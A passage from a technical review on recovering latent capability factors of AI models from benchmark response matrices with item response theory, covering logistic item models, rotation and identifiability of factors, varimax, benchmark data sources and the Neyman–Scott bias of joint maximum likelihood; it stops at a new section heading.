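# Recovering latent capability factors of AI models from large benchmark matrices with item response theory

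## Response matrices and item response models

Item response theory (IRT) is the branch of statistics that uses people's answers to individual test questions to infer what the test measures and how well each person does on it. It comes from education and psychology. *Item Response Theory* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) traces its history from Charles Spearman's 1904 factor model of intelligence, through the equations that Georg Rasch and Allan Birnbaum published in the 1960s, to PISA, the international comparison of school systems, which relies on IRT today.

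In recent years researchers have put AI systems in the place of the pupils. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions. When N AI models work through J questions, the result is a table with a row for each AI model and a column for each question, or item, usually with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This table is the response matrix. The hope is that a few hidden quantities, the latent factors, account for most of the pattern in it, so that thousands of columns reduce to K numbers per AI model, with K perhaps two or five, and that those numbers deserve the name of capabilities. (The word "model" does double duty in this field. An AI model is the system that sits the test; a statistical model is the equation that a researcher fits to its answers.)

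In the invented response matrix below, items 1 to 3 are arithmetic, items 4 to 6 are history, and items 1 and 4 are easy.

| AI model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4/6 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4/6 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6/6 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2/6 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |

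Accuracy, the average of a row, is the same for models A and B. But A solved all the arithmetic items and only the easy history item, while B did the reverse, which matters to anyone choosing between them for bookkeeping. Accuracy also gives item 4 the same weight as item 2, even though every AI model solved item 4 and it therefore can't distinguish between them.

### From one ability to several

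In all the item response models below, each AI model has an ability, each item has its own parameters, and an S-shaped curve f, called the link function, turns a combination of these into a probability. f is usually the logistic curve f(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which equals 0.5 at x = 0, 0.88 at x = 2 and 0.12 at x = −2.

The one-parameter or Rasch model is the simplest:

P(right) = f(θ_i − b_j)

Here θ_i is the ability of AI model i, and b_j is the difficulty of item j. An AI model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly.

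The two-parameter logistic model (2PL) adds a discrimination a_j, which sets how steeply the chance of a right answer rises with ability: P(right) = f(a_j(θ_i − b_j)). Multiplying out gives

P(right) = f(d_j + a_jθ_i)

with an intercept d_j = −a_jb_j that is high for easy items. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, fitted the 2PL to the answers of 102 language models and found that many items with low discrimination simply had wrong labels. Published discriminations need some care, because conventions differ. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, put a constant of 1.702 in front of a_j, so the same curve gets a smaller discrimination in their notation than in that of Hofmann and colleagues.

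The three-parameter logistic model (3PL) adds a floor c_j for lucky guesses:

P(right) = c_j + (1 − c_j) f(d_j + a_jθ_i)

*LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the 2PL for a matrix of 4,272 AI models and 13,232 items from MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a benchmark of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. The 3PL seems the natural choice for such questions, since a sensible c_j is about 0.25. The consistency proof in *A Note on Exploratory Item Factor Analysis by Singular Value Decomposition* (Zhang, Chen and Li, 2019) rules out the 3PL, because it requires a curve that falls to zero and the 3PL's curve levels off at c_j.

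In the Rasch model and the 2PL, A's answers affect the estimate of A's ability only through the sum of a_j over the items that A solved. The Rasch model sets every a_j to 1, so this sum is the number of right answers, and A and B get the same ability because their counts are equal. The 2PL can give them different abilities, but still on a single scale. The one that solved the more discriminating items gets the higher estimate, and the fitted equation then gives that AI model a better chance on every item, in both arithmetic and history.

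Recording that A is better at one thing and B at another takes more than one factor. In the multidimensional 2PL the ability θ_i becomes a list of K numbers, one for each factor, and each item has K loadings, which measure how strongly its outcome depends on each factor:

P(right) = f(d_j + a_j·θ_i) = f(d_j + a_j1θ_i1 + … + a_jKθ_iK)

*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) applies the same series of increasingly complex item response models to AI models, from the one-parameter version to one with a loading vector for every item.

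Suppose item 2 has intercept −0.5, a loading of 1.5 on an arithmetic factor and a loading of 0.2 on a history factor, and that A has abilities (1, −1) and B has abilities (−1, 1). For A, the sum is −0.5 + 1.5 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.8, and the probability is f(0.8) = 1/(1 + 0.449) = 0.69. For B, the sum is −1.8 and the probability is 0.14. The analyst chose the names "arithmetic" and "history", since rotating the axes would change all these abilities and loadings without changing either probability.

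Item response models also assume local independence, which means that once the abilities and item parameters are fixed, all the answers are statistically independent. If item 3 has the same parameters as item 2, A's chance of solving both is 0.69 × 0.69, or 0.48. Any correlation between two columns of the matrix must therefore come from the factors, which is why these correlations can be used to recover them. The assumption fails when two questions depend on the same reading passage and an AI model that misreads the passage misses both. A fitting method that assumes independence may then report the effect of the shared passage as a capability. The assumption can also fail across rows, because two AI models with a common ancestor may share particular mistakes that their abilities do not explain.

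### Linear factor analysis, PCA and the singular value decomposition

Linear factor analysis omits the logistic curve and sets the score equal to d_j + a_j·θ_i plus normally distributed noise, which suits continuous measurements. On a column of zeros and ones, it can predict a "probability" of 1.2. It also assumes that equal increases in ability always raise the predicted score by the same amount, even on an item that an AI model already solves 98 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues describe how the two approaches are related. If a hidden continuous score follows a linear factor model and only whether it exceeds zero is recorded, the resulting ones and zeros follow an item response model with a normal curve in place of the logistic one.

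Principal component analysis (PCA) is a computation, and it needs no story about how the answers came about. It subtracts the mean from each column and then applies the singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a matrix into a sum of simple layers ordered by size. A layer is simple when one number per row, multiplied by one number per column, generates all of it. Take AI models A, B and C from the matrix above, and only the harder items 2, 3, 5 and 6:

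| AI model | Answers | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 0, 0 | ½, ½, ½, ½ | ½, ½, −½, −½ |
| B | 0, 0, 1, 1 | ½, ½, ½, ½ | −½, −½, ½, ½ |
| C | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The two layers add up exactly to the answers. The first gives each AI model's accuracy on the four items. The second contrasts arithmetic with history, with A at one end, B at the other and C in the middle. The layers' sizes, called singular values, are √6 (about 2.45) and √2 (about 1.41). A real response matrix also has many smaller layers that are mostly noise, so the analyst keeps only the few largest.

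The top components from a PCA of a response matrix are sometimes read as capabilities. Zhang and colleagues argue that plain PCA does not fit an item response model, because the link function makes the relation between factors and probabilities nonlinear. Their method runs the SVD twice and applies the inverse link function between the two runs.

### Joint and marginal maximum likelihood

Most other methods look for the parameter values that make the observed matrix most probable. Joint maximum likelihood treats abilities and item parameters alike as fixed unknowns. Write P_ij for the probability that AI model i solves item j, and y_ij for the actual 1 or 0. Local independence turns the probability of the whole matrix into a product over its cells, in which each right answer contributes P_ij and each wrong answer 1 − P_ij:

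L = ∏_i ∏_j P_ij^(y_ij) (1 − P_ij)^(1 − y_ij)

A computer maximises the likelihood by alternately updating the abilities with the items held fixed and the items with the abilities held fixed. Takayama and Shimizu point out that convergence does not guarantee the best overall solution, because abilities and discriminations multiply each other. Fitting a single factor to the matrix of Xie and colleagues would mean estimating 4,272 abilities and 26,464 item parameters from 56.5 million answers. Perfect scores cause a different problem. C solved every item, so raising C's ability always raises the likelihood, and no finite estimate exists. Item 4 has the same problem. Chen, Li and Zhang (2017), in *Joint Maximum Likelihood Estimation for High-dimensional Exploratory Item Factor Analysis*, solve this by capping the size of all parameters. Psychometricians had long distrusted the joint method because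 its item estimates need not approach their true values when only the number of test-takers grows. Letting the number of items grow too removes this problem.

Marginal maximum likelihood, which R. Darrell Bock and Murray Aitkin made practical in 1981, removes the abilities from the list of unknowns. It assumes that they come from some distribution, typically a normal one, averages the probability of each row over that distribution, and maximises the product of the averages over the item parameters alone:

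L = ∏_i ∫ [∏_j P_j(θ)^(y_ij) (1 − P_j(θ))^(1 − y_ij)] h(θ) dθ

P_j(θ) is the chance that an AI model of ability θ solves item j, and h is the assumed distribution of ability. The average is an integral in K dimensions, and the computation needed to evaluate it on a grid grows exponentially with K. With 20 points per factor, the grid has 400 points for two factors and 3.2 million for five. Chen, Li and Zhang report that psychometricians recommend the standard grid method for at most five factors. The assumed distribution also has to be right, which is a reasonable assumption for a large random sample of pupils. But Xie and colleagues warn that the abilities of AI models may be skewed, clustered or multimodal, which is partly why they choose the joint approach.

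### Where the matrices come from

Fitting any of these statistical models to individual items requires each AI model's answer to each item, but most published results are averages. In a benchmark-level score matrix, each column is a whole benchmark and each entry is an average score. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied linear factor analysis to one such matrix, using scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and settled on a single factor. Linear methods are easier to defend for benchmark-level scores because an average over hundreds of items is much closer to a continuous measurement than a single answer is.

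Averaging does little harm if each benchmark measures a single factor. If arithmetic and history were separate benchmarks, A would score 3/3 and 1/3, B would score 1/3 and 3/3, and the averages would still show the difference between them. Often nobody knows whether a benchmark measures a single factor. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) examined a task from bAbI, a set of short reasoning puzzles, that should test basic deduction ("Sheep are afraid of mice. … Jessica is a sheep"). The items' loadings formed three clusters, which matched the animal in the answer key; all 240 items with the answer "sheep" were in one cluster. The AI models differed partly in which animal they tended to name, and an average over the task could not have shown this.

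The same paper introduces OpenEval, a public archive of more than 10.7 million individual responses in a common format. Its data sets each cover between 11 and 252 AI models. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a crowdsourced repository of the same name that is broader but less detailed. By 4 May 2026 it held over 200,000 aggregate results, with files of individual answers as an optional extra. The repository also records how each score was produced, where the source gives this information. This is important because published MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B include both 63.7 and 48.8, a difference that arose because two groups used different testing software.

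The largest complete tables come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which Hugging Face ran from 2023 and has since archived. Hugging Face says it tested over 11,000 AI models. Every model answered the same questions in the same order. The first version covered six benchmarks. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard v1* explains where to find each model's inputs and outputs, and its *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive* lists 7,059 data sets. A second version with six harder benchmarks followed in June 2024, and its detail files have about 43,200 rows per model. The leaderboard had stopped taking submissions by 13 March 2025, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). All its entrants were open-source, so the tables lack the strongest commercial systems, and they also lack newer models.

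Some researchers collect their own data instead. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) ran about a hundred AI models on translated versions of a mathematics benchmark and of MMLU, collecting 568,900 answers.

| Source | AI models | Columns |
|---|---|---|
| First Open LLM Leaderboard, MMLU part (Xie and colleagues) | 4,272 | 13,232 items |
| OpenEval | 444 | over 160,000 items |
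| Translated mathematics (*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*) | 102 | 2,750 items |
| Translated MMLU (same study) | 103 | 2,800 items |
| Second Open LLM Leaderboard, average scores | 4,576 | 6 benchmarks |
| Artificial Analysis scores (*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*) | 156 | 10 benchmarks |
| Every Eval Ever (Batzner and colleagues) | 22,235 | 2,273 benchmarks |

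Only the Open LLM Leaderboard has both thousands of rows and thousands of item columns. OpenEval's responses would fill about 15 percent of a table with 444 rows and 160,000 columns.

### The question

Suppose that the answers in an N × J response matrix really did arise from P(right) = f(d_j + a_j·θ_i), with local independence and a small K. Can a statistician who sees only the matrix recover the abilities and loadings, up to a rotation, with an error that shrinks to zero as N and J both grow? Theorems exist that answer yes, under conditions. Their bearing on AI depends on how nearly benchmark data meet those conditions, and four of them are open to test:

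1. The form of the scores. The theory for binary items expects zeros and ones from a smooth curve. Benchmarks also produce guessing floors, averages, and the probability that an AI model assigns to the correct option.
2. The set of AI models. There must be many of them, and their answers must be independent once their abilities are fixed. About 98 percent of the AI models in the matrix of Xie and colleagues are community variants, most of them descended from a small number of closely related originals.
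3. The coverage of the matrix, meaning which cells hold an answer at all and why the others are empty.
4. The choice of items. Benchmark authors write and select their questions for their own reasons, and nobody draws them at random from a defined population of tasks.

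## What counts as recovering a capability factor

A claim to have recovered capability factors from a response matrix can mean any of five things, each stronger than the one before.

| Target | What the statistician gets right | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Response probabilities | The chance that each AI model solves each item, on average over the matrix | A factor that matters to few items |
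| Loadings up to rotation | The K-dimensional space of factors, for most items and AI models | Particular items and AI models |
| Single abilities and loadings | The position of every item and every AI model in that space | The direction of the axes |
| Unique axes | One set of axes, which anyone else would also find | The meaning of the axes |
| Named axes | An axis that really measures, say, reasoning | |

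A statistical model can estimate the probabilities well without estimating the loadings well. If language ability affects only 10 of 10,000 items, a statistical model with no language factor can still predict the other 9,990 columns well, so its error is small on average even though it misses a whole factor. Loadings can also be impossible to separate. If every AI model's maths ability θ equals its language ability, then a_1θ + a_2θ = (a_1 + a_2)θ, and the probabilities depend only on the sum of the two loadings. Theorems about loadings therefore assume that the AI models differ in K independent ways and that enough items depend on each factor, which theorems about probabilities often don't need to assume.

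### Why the axes can turn freely

Put the loadings in a matrix A with one row per item, and the abilities in a matrix Θ with one column per AI model. Leaving the intercepts aside, the product AΘ contains every sum a_j·θ_i. For any invertible K × K matrix G,

AΘ = A(GG⁻¹)Θ = (AG)(G⁻¹Θ).

The loadings AG and abilities G⁻¹Θ give the same sums as A and Θ, and therefore the same probabilities, so no amount of data can distinguish the two versions. Statisticians call this rotation indeterminacy, although G can also stretch the axes or tilt them towards each other.

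We can describe the same three invented AI models and three items with either maths and language axes or "general" and "difference" axes. General ability is half the sum of maths and language ability, and difference is half the gap between them.

| AI model | Maths | Language | General | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Z | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

| Item | Maths loading | Language loading | General loading | Difference loading |
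|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Reading | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Word problem | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Let every item have intercept −1. On the maths and language axes, X's sum for the algebra item is −1 + 1.5 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 2. On the other axes it is −1 + 1.5 × 1 + 1.5 × 1 = 2. The probability is 0.88 either way. Y's sum for the same item is −1 on both sets of axes, which gives 0.27. The match extends to any AI model and any item, because

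a_Mθ_M + a_Lθ_L = (a_M + a_L)(θ_M + θ_L)/2 + (a_M − a_L)(θ_M − θ_L)/2.

Researchers could interpret these data as two separate skills or as a general ability plus a minor contrast, and the evidence would be the same for both. Published analyses take the second form. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), for example, all benchmarks load positively on the first principal component, and the second component separates two groups of benchmarks. PCA always produces a first component with all-positive loadings when all the columns of a table correlate positively.

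### Most entries or every entry

Some theorems about abilities and loadings promise that the average error shrinks to zero, and others that the largest error does. Suppose that a matrix has 10,000 items, that the estimated loadings of 100 of them (1 percent) are off by 1 even after the best possible rotation, and that these 100 stay wrong for ever, however many AI models and items the researchers add. If the other errors vanish, the average squared error is 0.01 at 10,000 items and 0.0001 at a million. This is average consistency. The largest error is still 1, so entrywise consistency fails. (If 1 percent of the new items came out wrong too, the average would level off at 0.01, and even average consistency would fail.)

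The difference matters when the 100 bad items make up a whole small benchmark that someone cares about. It also matters for rankings. Chen, Li and Zhang (2017), in *Structured Latent Factor Analysis for Large-scale Data*, prove that the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order along a factor goes to zero if the factor is identifiable and near-ties are rare. A thousand AI models form 499,500 pairs, so even if only 0.1 percent are in the wrong order, that is about 500 pairs, and the top two models may be one of them.

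Cui and Xu (2026), in *Identifiability and Inference for Generalized Latent Factor Models*, prove the stronger result as well. In their setting, the largest error in any loading or ability shrinks to zero as N and J grow, at a rate that depends on the smaller of the two. They assume a complete matrix, local independence, a known K, bounded parameters and a smooth link function. They also assume that the axes are already fixed.

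### What fixes the axes

With K factors, G has K² entries, so a unique solution requires at least K² constraints: 4 for two factors and 25 for five. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) lists this identification problem among the remaining theoretical challenges in extending its method to several factors. Cui and Xu work out which constraints are enough to make the solution unique, apart from the order and signs of the factors.

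A common first step is to require that the abilities be uncorrelated and have variance 1. With five factors, this supplies 15 of the 25 constraints. Exploratory factor analysis gets the other 10 by also requiring the columns of loadings to be orthogonal, meaning that the item-by-item products of any two columns sum to zero. This is mathematically convenient, but Cui and Xu consider it too restrictive for most scientific uses. In the example above, if maths and language ability are correlated but have the same variance, their half-sum and half-difference are uncorrelated. Requiring uncorrelated abilities then rules out the maths and language axes and allows the general and difference axes.

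The alternative is to state in advance that certain items do not depend on certain factors, which puts zeros in the loading matrix. If the abilities are uncorrelated, K(K − 1)/2 zeros can be enough, but only in the right places. With three factors, three zeros are enough if item 1 depends only on factor 1, and item 2 depends on factors 1 and 2 but not on factor 3. Three zeros are not enough if item 1 does not depend on factor 1 and item 2 depends only on factor 1, because factors 2 and 3 can then still rotate freely around each other.

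Cui and Xu also show that one zero per factor, each in a different item, is not enough to determine the loadings. Their example has three items with loadings (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 2, 0). A rotation turns these into (0, 1.15, 0.82), (0.71, 0, 1.22) and (1.41, 1.73, 0), rounded to two decimals. The loadings are different, but the zeros are in the same places and the probabilities are the same.

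Their general conditions are as follows.

- **Uncorrelated abilities.** It must be possible to order the factors so that the r-th factor has r − 1 items with a zero loading on it. The loadings of these items on the first r factors must also be linearly independent.
- **Correlated abilities.** Each factor needs K − 1 items with a zero loading on it, and the loadings of these items on the other K − 1 factors must be linearly independent. This takes K(K − 1) zeros in all.

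Each condition is sufficient, and it is also necessary if the researcher sets only the minimum number of loadings to zero. The simplest way to meet the condition for correlated abilities is to choose one "pure" item per factor, which depends only on that factor. Cui and Xu chose one pure question for each of five traits in a personality questionnaire with 300 questions and 1,149 respondents. This set 20 of the 1,500 loadings to zero and left the rest free.

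A minimal set of zeros only picks one of many equivalent solutions. It changes no predicted probability, so the fit can't reveal a false zero. Suppose a researcher correctly treats the reading item as pure language but wrongly treats the word problem as pure maths. The axis labelled "maths" now measures maths plus language, so X, with a true maths ability of 2, and Y, with one of 0, both score 2 on it. The algebra item gets a language loading of −1.5 to compensate, and every predicted probability stays the same.

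The choice of constraints also affects the error bars. Software often computes the standard error of an item's loadings as if the abilities were known. Cui and Xu prove that this standard error is correct in large samples under the exploratory constraints, but too small under all the prescribed-zero constraints they study. When a few items fix the axes, sampling error in those items rotates the axes and shifts every other estimated loading and ability. In simulations with 400 to 1,000 respondents and 200 to 600 items, the usual 95 percent intervals for abilities contained the true value only about 80 percent of the time. Adding the extra terms from their theorem brought coverage close to 95 percent. An error bar on an AI model's "maths ability" is therefore valid only for the particular way the maths axis was fixed.

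### Letting the data choose the rotation

Varimax, which the psychologist Henry Kaiser introduced in 1958, doesn't require specifying in advance which loadings are zero. It searches all orthogonal rotations for the one that maximises the variance of the squared loadings within each column, summed over the columns. This favours columns with a few large loadings and many close to zero. In the example above, the maths and language loadings score 1.07 on this criterion, and the general and difference loadings score 0.59 after rescaling to make the change a pure rotation, so of these two varimax selects maths and language.

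Researchers have long disputed whether this preference reveals anything about the world. In 1956 T. W. Anderson and Herman Rubin showed that if the factors follow a normal distribution, all rotations fit equally well, which implies that the rotated axes cannot estimate anything meaningful. Textbooks report this result and add that rotation often makes factors easier to interpret in practice. Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, explain that both can be true because the normal distribution is an exception. By a theorem of James Clerk Maxwell, it is the only distribution of independent variables that looks the same after every rotation. For example, a scatter plot of two independent normal abilities is a round cloud, which looks the same however it is turned. If most points are close to zero on at least one factor, the plot has arms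 that lie along the true axes, and varimax can find them.

Rohe and Zeng assume that the factors are independent and have heavier tails than a normal distribution. Any variable that equals zero more than five sixths of the time has such tails. Under these assumptions, they prove that PCA followed by varimax recovers the individual factors. Han and Zhang (2022), in *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*, add that success depends on the number of factors relative to the sample size, and describe when varimax fails.

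AI models' abilities are probably not independent, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Sparse loadings are more plausible, since a history question may need no algebra. But every question in a text benchmark requires some reading, and varimax tends to break up a factor that affects all items.

### Designs that state what each item measures

Chen, Li and Zhang study tests whose designers specify in advance which factors each item measures. They record this in a design matrix of zeros and ones, where a zero forces the corresponding loading to be zero. They ask which design matrices make a factor identifiable when there are infinitely many AI models and items.

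Their answer depends on item types, where an item's type is the set of factors it measures. The relevant types are those that include factor k and make up a lasting share of the items as the test grows. Factor k is identifiable if and only if it is the only factor that all these types have in common.

Suppose that half the items measure reading alone, and the other half measure reading and maths together. The types that include reading are {reading} and {reading, maths}, which have only reading in common, so reading is identifiable. The only type that includes maths is {reading, maths}, so maths is not identifiable, even with infinitely many maths items. The algebra behind this is short. For any number c,

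a_Rθ_R + a_Mθ_M = (a_R − c·a_M)θ_R + a_M(θ_M + cθ_R).

We can add any amount c of reading ability to the "maths" factor and adjust the reading loadings to compensate, without changing any declared zero. Chen and colleagues prove that no consistent estimator of the maths factor exists in such a case. This is a practical concern for AI benchmarks, where maths questions are usually written text.

A factor can be identifiable without pure items. For example, if a third of the items measure factors 1 and 2, a third measure 1 and 3, and a third measure 2 and 3, then all three factors are identifiable. Whenever the condition holds, joint maximum likelihood with the declared zeros and capped parameters recovers the factor, up to scale and sign. Without a design matrix, one can recover only the space that the factors span.

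Cui and Xu need only a handful of items with zeros, while Chen and colleagues need each type of item to keep a non-negligible share as more items are added. The results are compatible because Cui and Xu also assume that their few chosen items load on the other factors in independent ways. Chen and colleagues make no such assumption about any single item, so an item that is allowed to measure a factor can still have a loading of zero on it.

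In *SkillEval*, Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026) apply a design matrix to real AI data. They used results from 3,811 language models on 9,523 items from five benchmarks, asked another language model which skills each item requires, and merged the answers into 100 skills. They then fitted a neural network that predicts answers to each item using only that item's skills. They compared it with IRTNet, a neural item response model with 232, 512 or 1,024 unlabelled dimensions. Both methods predicted held-out answers to items seen in training about equally well. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, SkillEval scored 81.7 and the three IRTNet versions scored between 81.4 and 81.7.

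IRTNet predicted probabilities accurately, but its axes were not reproducible. When Arda and colleagues retrained it from new random starting points, the average correlation between an AI-model dimension in one run and the same dimension in the next was 0.00, compared with 0.96 for SkillEval. Rotating one IRTNet run to match another as closely as possible raised the correlation to 0.43 with 232 dimensions and to only 0.10 with 1,024. It would have risen to 1 if the runs had differed only by an orthogonal rotation. Stretched or tilted axes may explain part of the gap, and many of the hundreds of dimensions may be noise.

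SkillEval's axes are stable partly because every run uses the same design matrix, so even a matrix of wrong labels could produce stable axes. To check the labels, Arda and colleagues had three annotators judge 780 pairs of a skill and a question, and the majority agreed in 83.6 percent of cases that the question required the skill. However, the zeros in the matrix hold the axes in place, and the annotators saw only pairs marked with a one. The average item has about 1.5 skills out of 100, so more than 98 percent of the matrix consists of zeros that nobody checked. Restricting the axes in this way also lowers performance on items excluded from both methods' training data, where SkillEval scored 72.2 and IRTNet about 75.

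### Is a stable factor a capability?

Even if the axes are unique and the estimates are accurate, it is unclear whether an axis deserves a name such as "reasoning", and researchers disagree about what would settle the question.

Capability has no agreed definition. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes two candidates. Under the first, an AI model is capable of addition if it reliably adds correctly over a stated range of inputs. Under the second, it is capable if some circuit inside it can add, whether or not that circuit is active. A latent factor is a dimension on which AI models differ, so it fits neither definition. If all the models could add equally well, no addition factor would appear in the matrix, even though they all had the capability.

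The choice of statistical model also involves assumptions about how abilities work. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that a score is evidence of capability only given a theory of capability, which evaluators usually leave unstated. In the multidimensional 2PL, high maths ability can compensate for low language ability on the same item. In some alternatives they describe, an AI model either has or hasn't mastered each skill, and an item such as 3 + 4 − 1 requires both addition and subtraction. The same answers can therefore yield different ability estimates under different statistical models, so the fitted factor depends partly on which one is chosen.

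A factor may also track something other than a capability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* fitted a linear factor model to the scores of 4,395 AI models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark of difficult reasoning problems. The general factor accounted for 72 percent of the variance that the factors explained, and a model's parameter count predicted 47 percent of the differences on that factor. The thesis concludes that the general factor is a proxy for model size.

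This conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The thesis's preferred statistical model includes size and uses logit-transformed scores, and its three factors account for 41, 36 and 14 percent of the explained variance. Without the size variable, the shares are nearly the same, at 41, 37 and 14 percent. The logit transformation therefore removed the dominant factor, whether or not the model included size. We would also expect a correlation with size if larger AI models really were more capable.

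Researchers who require more than statistical evidence before naming a factor differ on what else is needed. The psychometrician Denny Borsboom argues that a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and causes the scores. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) requires a theory that explains the capability and how it relates to other capabilities, along with test items that represent what the theory describes. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) applied a similar standard to its own data. It kept a single factor, partly for lack of a theory to justify others, even though some dependence on task content remained.

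A measurement need not settle what exists, according to a position that *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) traces to Samuel Messick and Michael Kane. They ask whether the conclusions that people draw from a score are warranted. On this view, a factor is adequate if it stays the same across analyses and predicts performance on new tasks, whatever it is called. The BIG-Bench Hard study offers some support. It estimated factors from part of the benchmark and used them to predict held-out subtasks. The average squared error was 1.16 for its own factors, 1.47 for principal components, and 3.56 for a prediction from size alone. The difference between the two factor methods was not statistically significant. One subtask with very large errors inflates all three averages, which fall to about 0.9, 1.0 and 2.4 without it.

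Successful prediction does not, however, show which names the factors should have. A regression that predicts a new task from maths and language ability can make the same predictions from general ability and the difference between maths and language ability, because it can adjust its coefficients. Held-out accuracy is evidence for the space of factors, and any fixed convention for choosing the axes will make them stable. This is enough to forecast scores or choose an AI model for a job, but not to establish that one particular axis is reasoning.

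An experiment could provide that kind of evidence. Suppose extra training on algebra raised an AI model's maths ability and left its language ability unchanged. On the general and difference axes, the same training would appear as equal rises in two abilities, which is a possible but less natural description. Such evidence comes from changing a model and testing it again, so a response matrix that records each model once does not contain it. The BIG-Bench Hard thesis therefore makes no causal claim for its factors.

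## Why both the number of AI models and the number of items must grow

Each new row of a response matrix adds K unknown abilities, and each new column adds an intercept and K loadings, so the number of unknowns grows with the data. If a researcher goes from 1,000 AI models to a million on the same 100 items, there are still only 100 answers about each AI model. The usual guarantee that maximum likelihood estimates approach the truth as data accumulate assumes a fixed number of unknowns, as when a pollster interviews more people to estimate the same few percentages. Without a fixed number of unknowns, the guarantee can fail however much data the researcher adds, if they add only AI models or only items.

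### The Neyman–Scott problem

Neyman and Scott (1948) gave the standard example of this failure in *Consistent Estimates Based on Partially Consistent Observations*. In their example, one instrument measures many different quantities, a few times each. They call the instrument's error variance σ² a structural parameter because it affects every measurement, and each measured quantity an incidental parameter because it affects only its own few measurements.

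Suppose each quantity is measured twice, giving x and x′. Maximum likelihood estimates the quantity as their midpoint, so the estimated error of each measurement is |x − x′|/2, and the estimated variance is the average of (x − x′)²/4 over all quantities. But (x − x′)² averages 2σ², where σ² is the true variance, so the estimate tends to σ²/2 as the number of quantities grows. With n measurements per quantity, it tends to σ²(n − 1)/n, so measuring more quantities does not remove the bias.

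The midpoint always fits the two measurements at least as well as the true value does. Each estimated quantity therefore absorbs some of the noise and makes the instrument look more precise than it is. These errors all go in the same direction, so they do not cancel. In this example, dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the problem, as Neyman and Scott acknowledge. In an item response model, the distortion generally depends on the unknown parameters, so no such simple factor removes it exactly.

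### Two AI models and endlessly many items

The same thing happens in the Rasch model when two AI models answer an unlimited number of items. Let δ = θ₁ − θ₂ be the gap between their abilities. Each difficulty b_j affects only two answers, so the difficulties are incidental and δ is structural.

Joint maximum likelihood estimates a difficulty b_j for every item j. If both AI models solve an item, the likelihood keeps rising as b_j goes to minus infinity, and in that limit the fitted probability of two right answers is 1 for any ability difference δ between the models. If both fail the item, b_j goes to plus infinity and the fitted probability of two wrong answers is likewise 1. So only the split items, which exactly one of the two models solved, carry information about δ.

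For a split item, setting the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to b_j to zero gives P₁ + P₂ = 1, where P₁ and P₂ are the fitted chances that the first and second AI model solve it. On the logistic curve this puts the estimated difficulty exactly halfway between the two abilities, so that P₁ = f(δ/2) and P₂ = 1 − f(δ/2). If the first AI model won a share w of the split items, each split item contributes on average

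2w log f(δ/2) + 2(1 − w) log(1 − f(δ/2))

to the log-likelihood. This is largest when f(δ/2) = w, which gives the estimate

δ̂ = 2 log(w/(1 − w)).

The true odds that the first AI model is the one that solved a split item are

P₁(1 − P₂) / [(1 − P₁)P₂] = e^(θ₁ − b_j) / e^(θ₂ − b_j) = e^δ,

with P₁ and P₂ now standing for the true chances. The difficulty cancels. As items accumulate, w therefore tends to f(δ), log(w/(1 − w)) tends to δ, and the estimate tends to 2δ.

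When the true gap between two AI models is 1 logit (the unit of the ability scale), the stronger model wins 73.1 percent of the split items, which are those that only one of the two answers correctly. As the number of items grows, the estimated gap becomes more precise, but it converges to 2 logits instead of 1. Someone relying on that estimate would expect the stronger model to win 88 percent of the split items on the next benchmark.

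The problem is symmetrical between models and items. According to Winsteps' *JMLE is inconsistent!*, a page from the manual of a program for Rasch analysis, two items whose difficulties differ by one logit are estimated to be two logits apart. Economists find the same doubling in yes-or-no data on people observed over time, and Newey (2007) gives it as an example of how severe the bias can be.

Adding AI models reduces the bias. If all the gaps are small, the same calculation for N AI models replaces the factor of 2 with N/(N − 1), which is 1.11 for ten AI models and 1.01 for a hundred. A uniform stretch also leaves the ranking unchanged. According to Winsteps, the bias is inconsequential for users who rescale the logits to other units anyway. That is reasonable if they need only the ranking or relative distances, but the stretched scale still gives wrong probabilities.

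### Conditional and marginal likelihood

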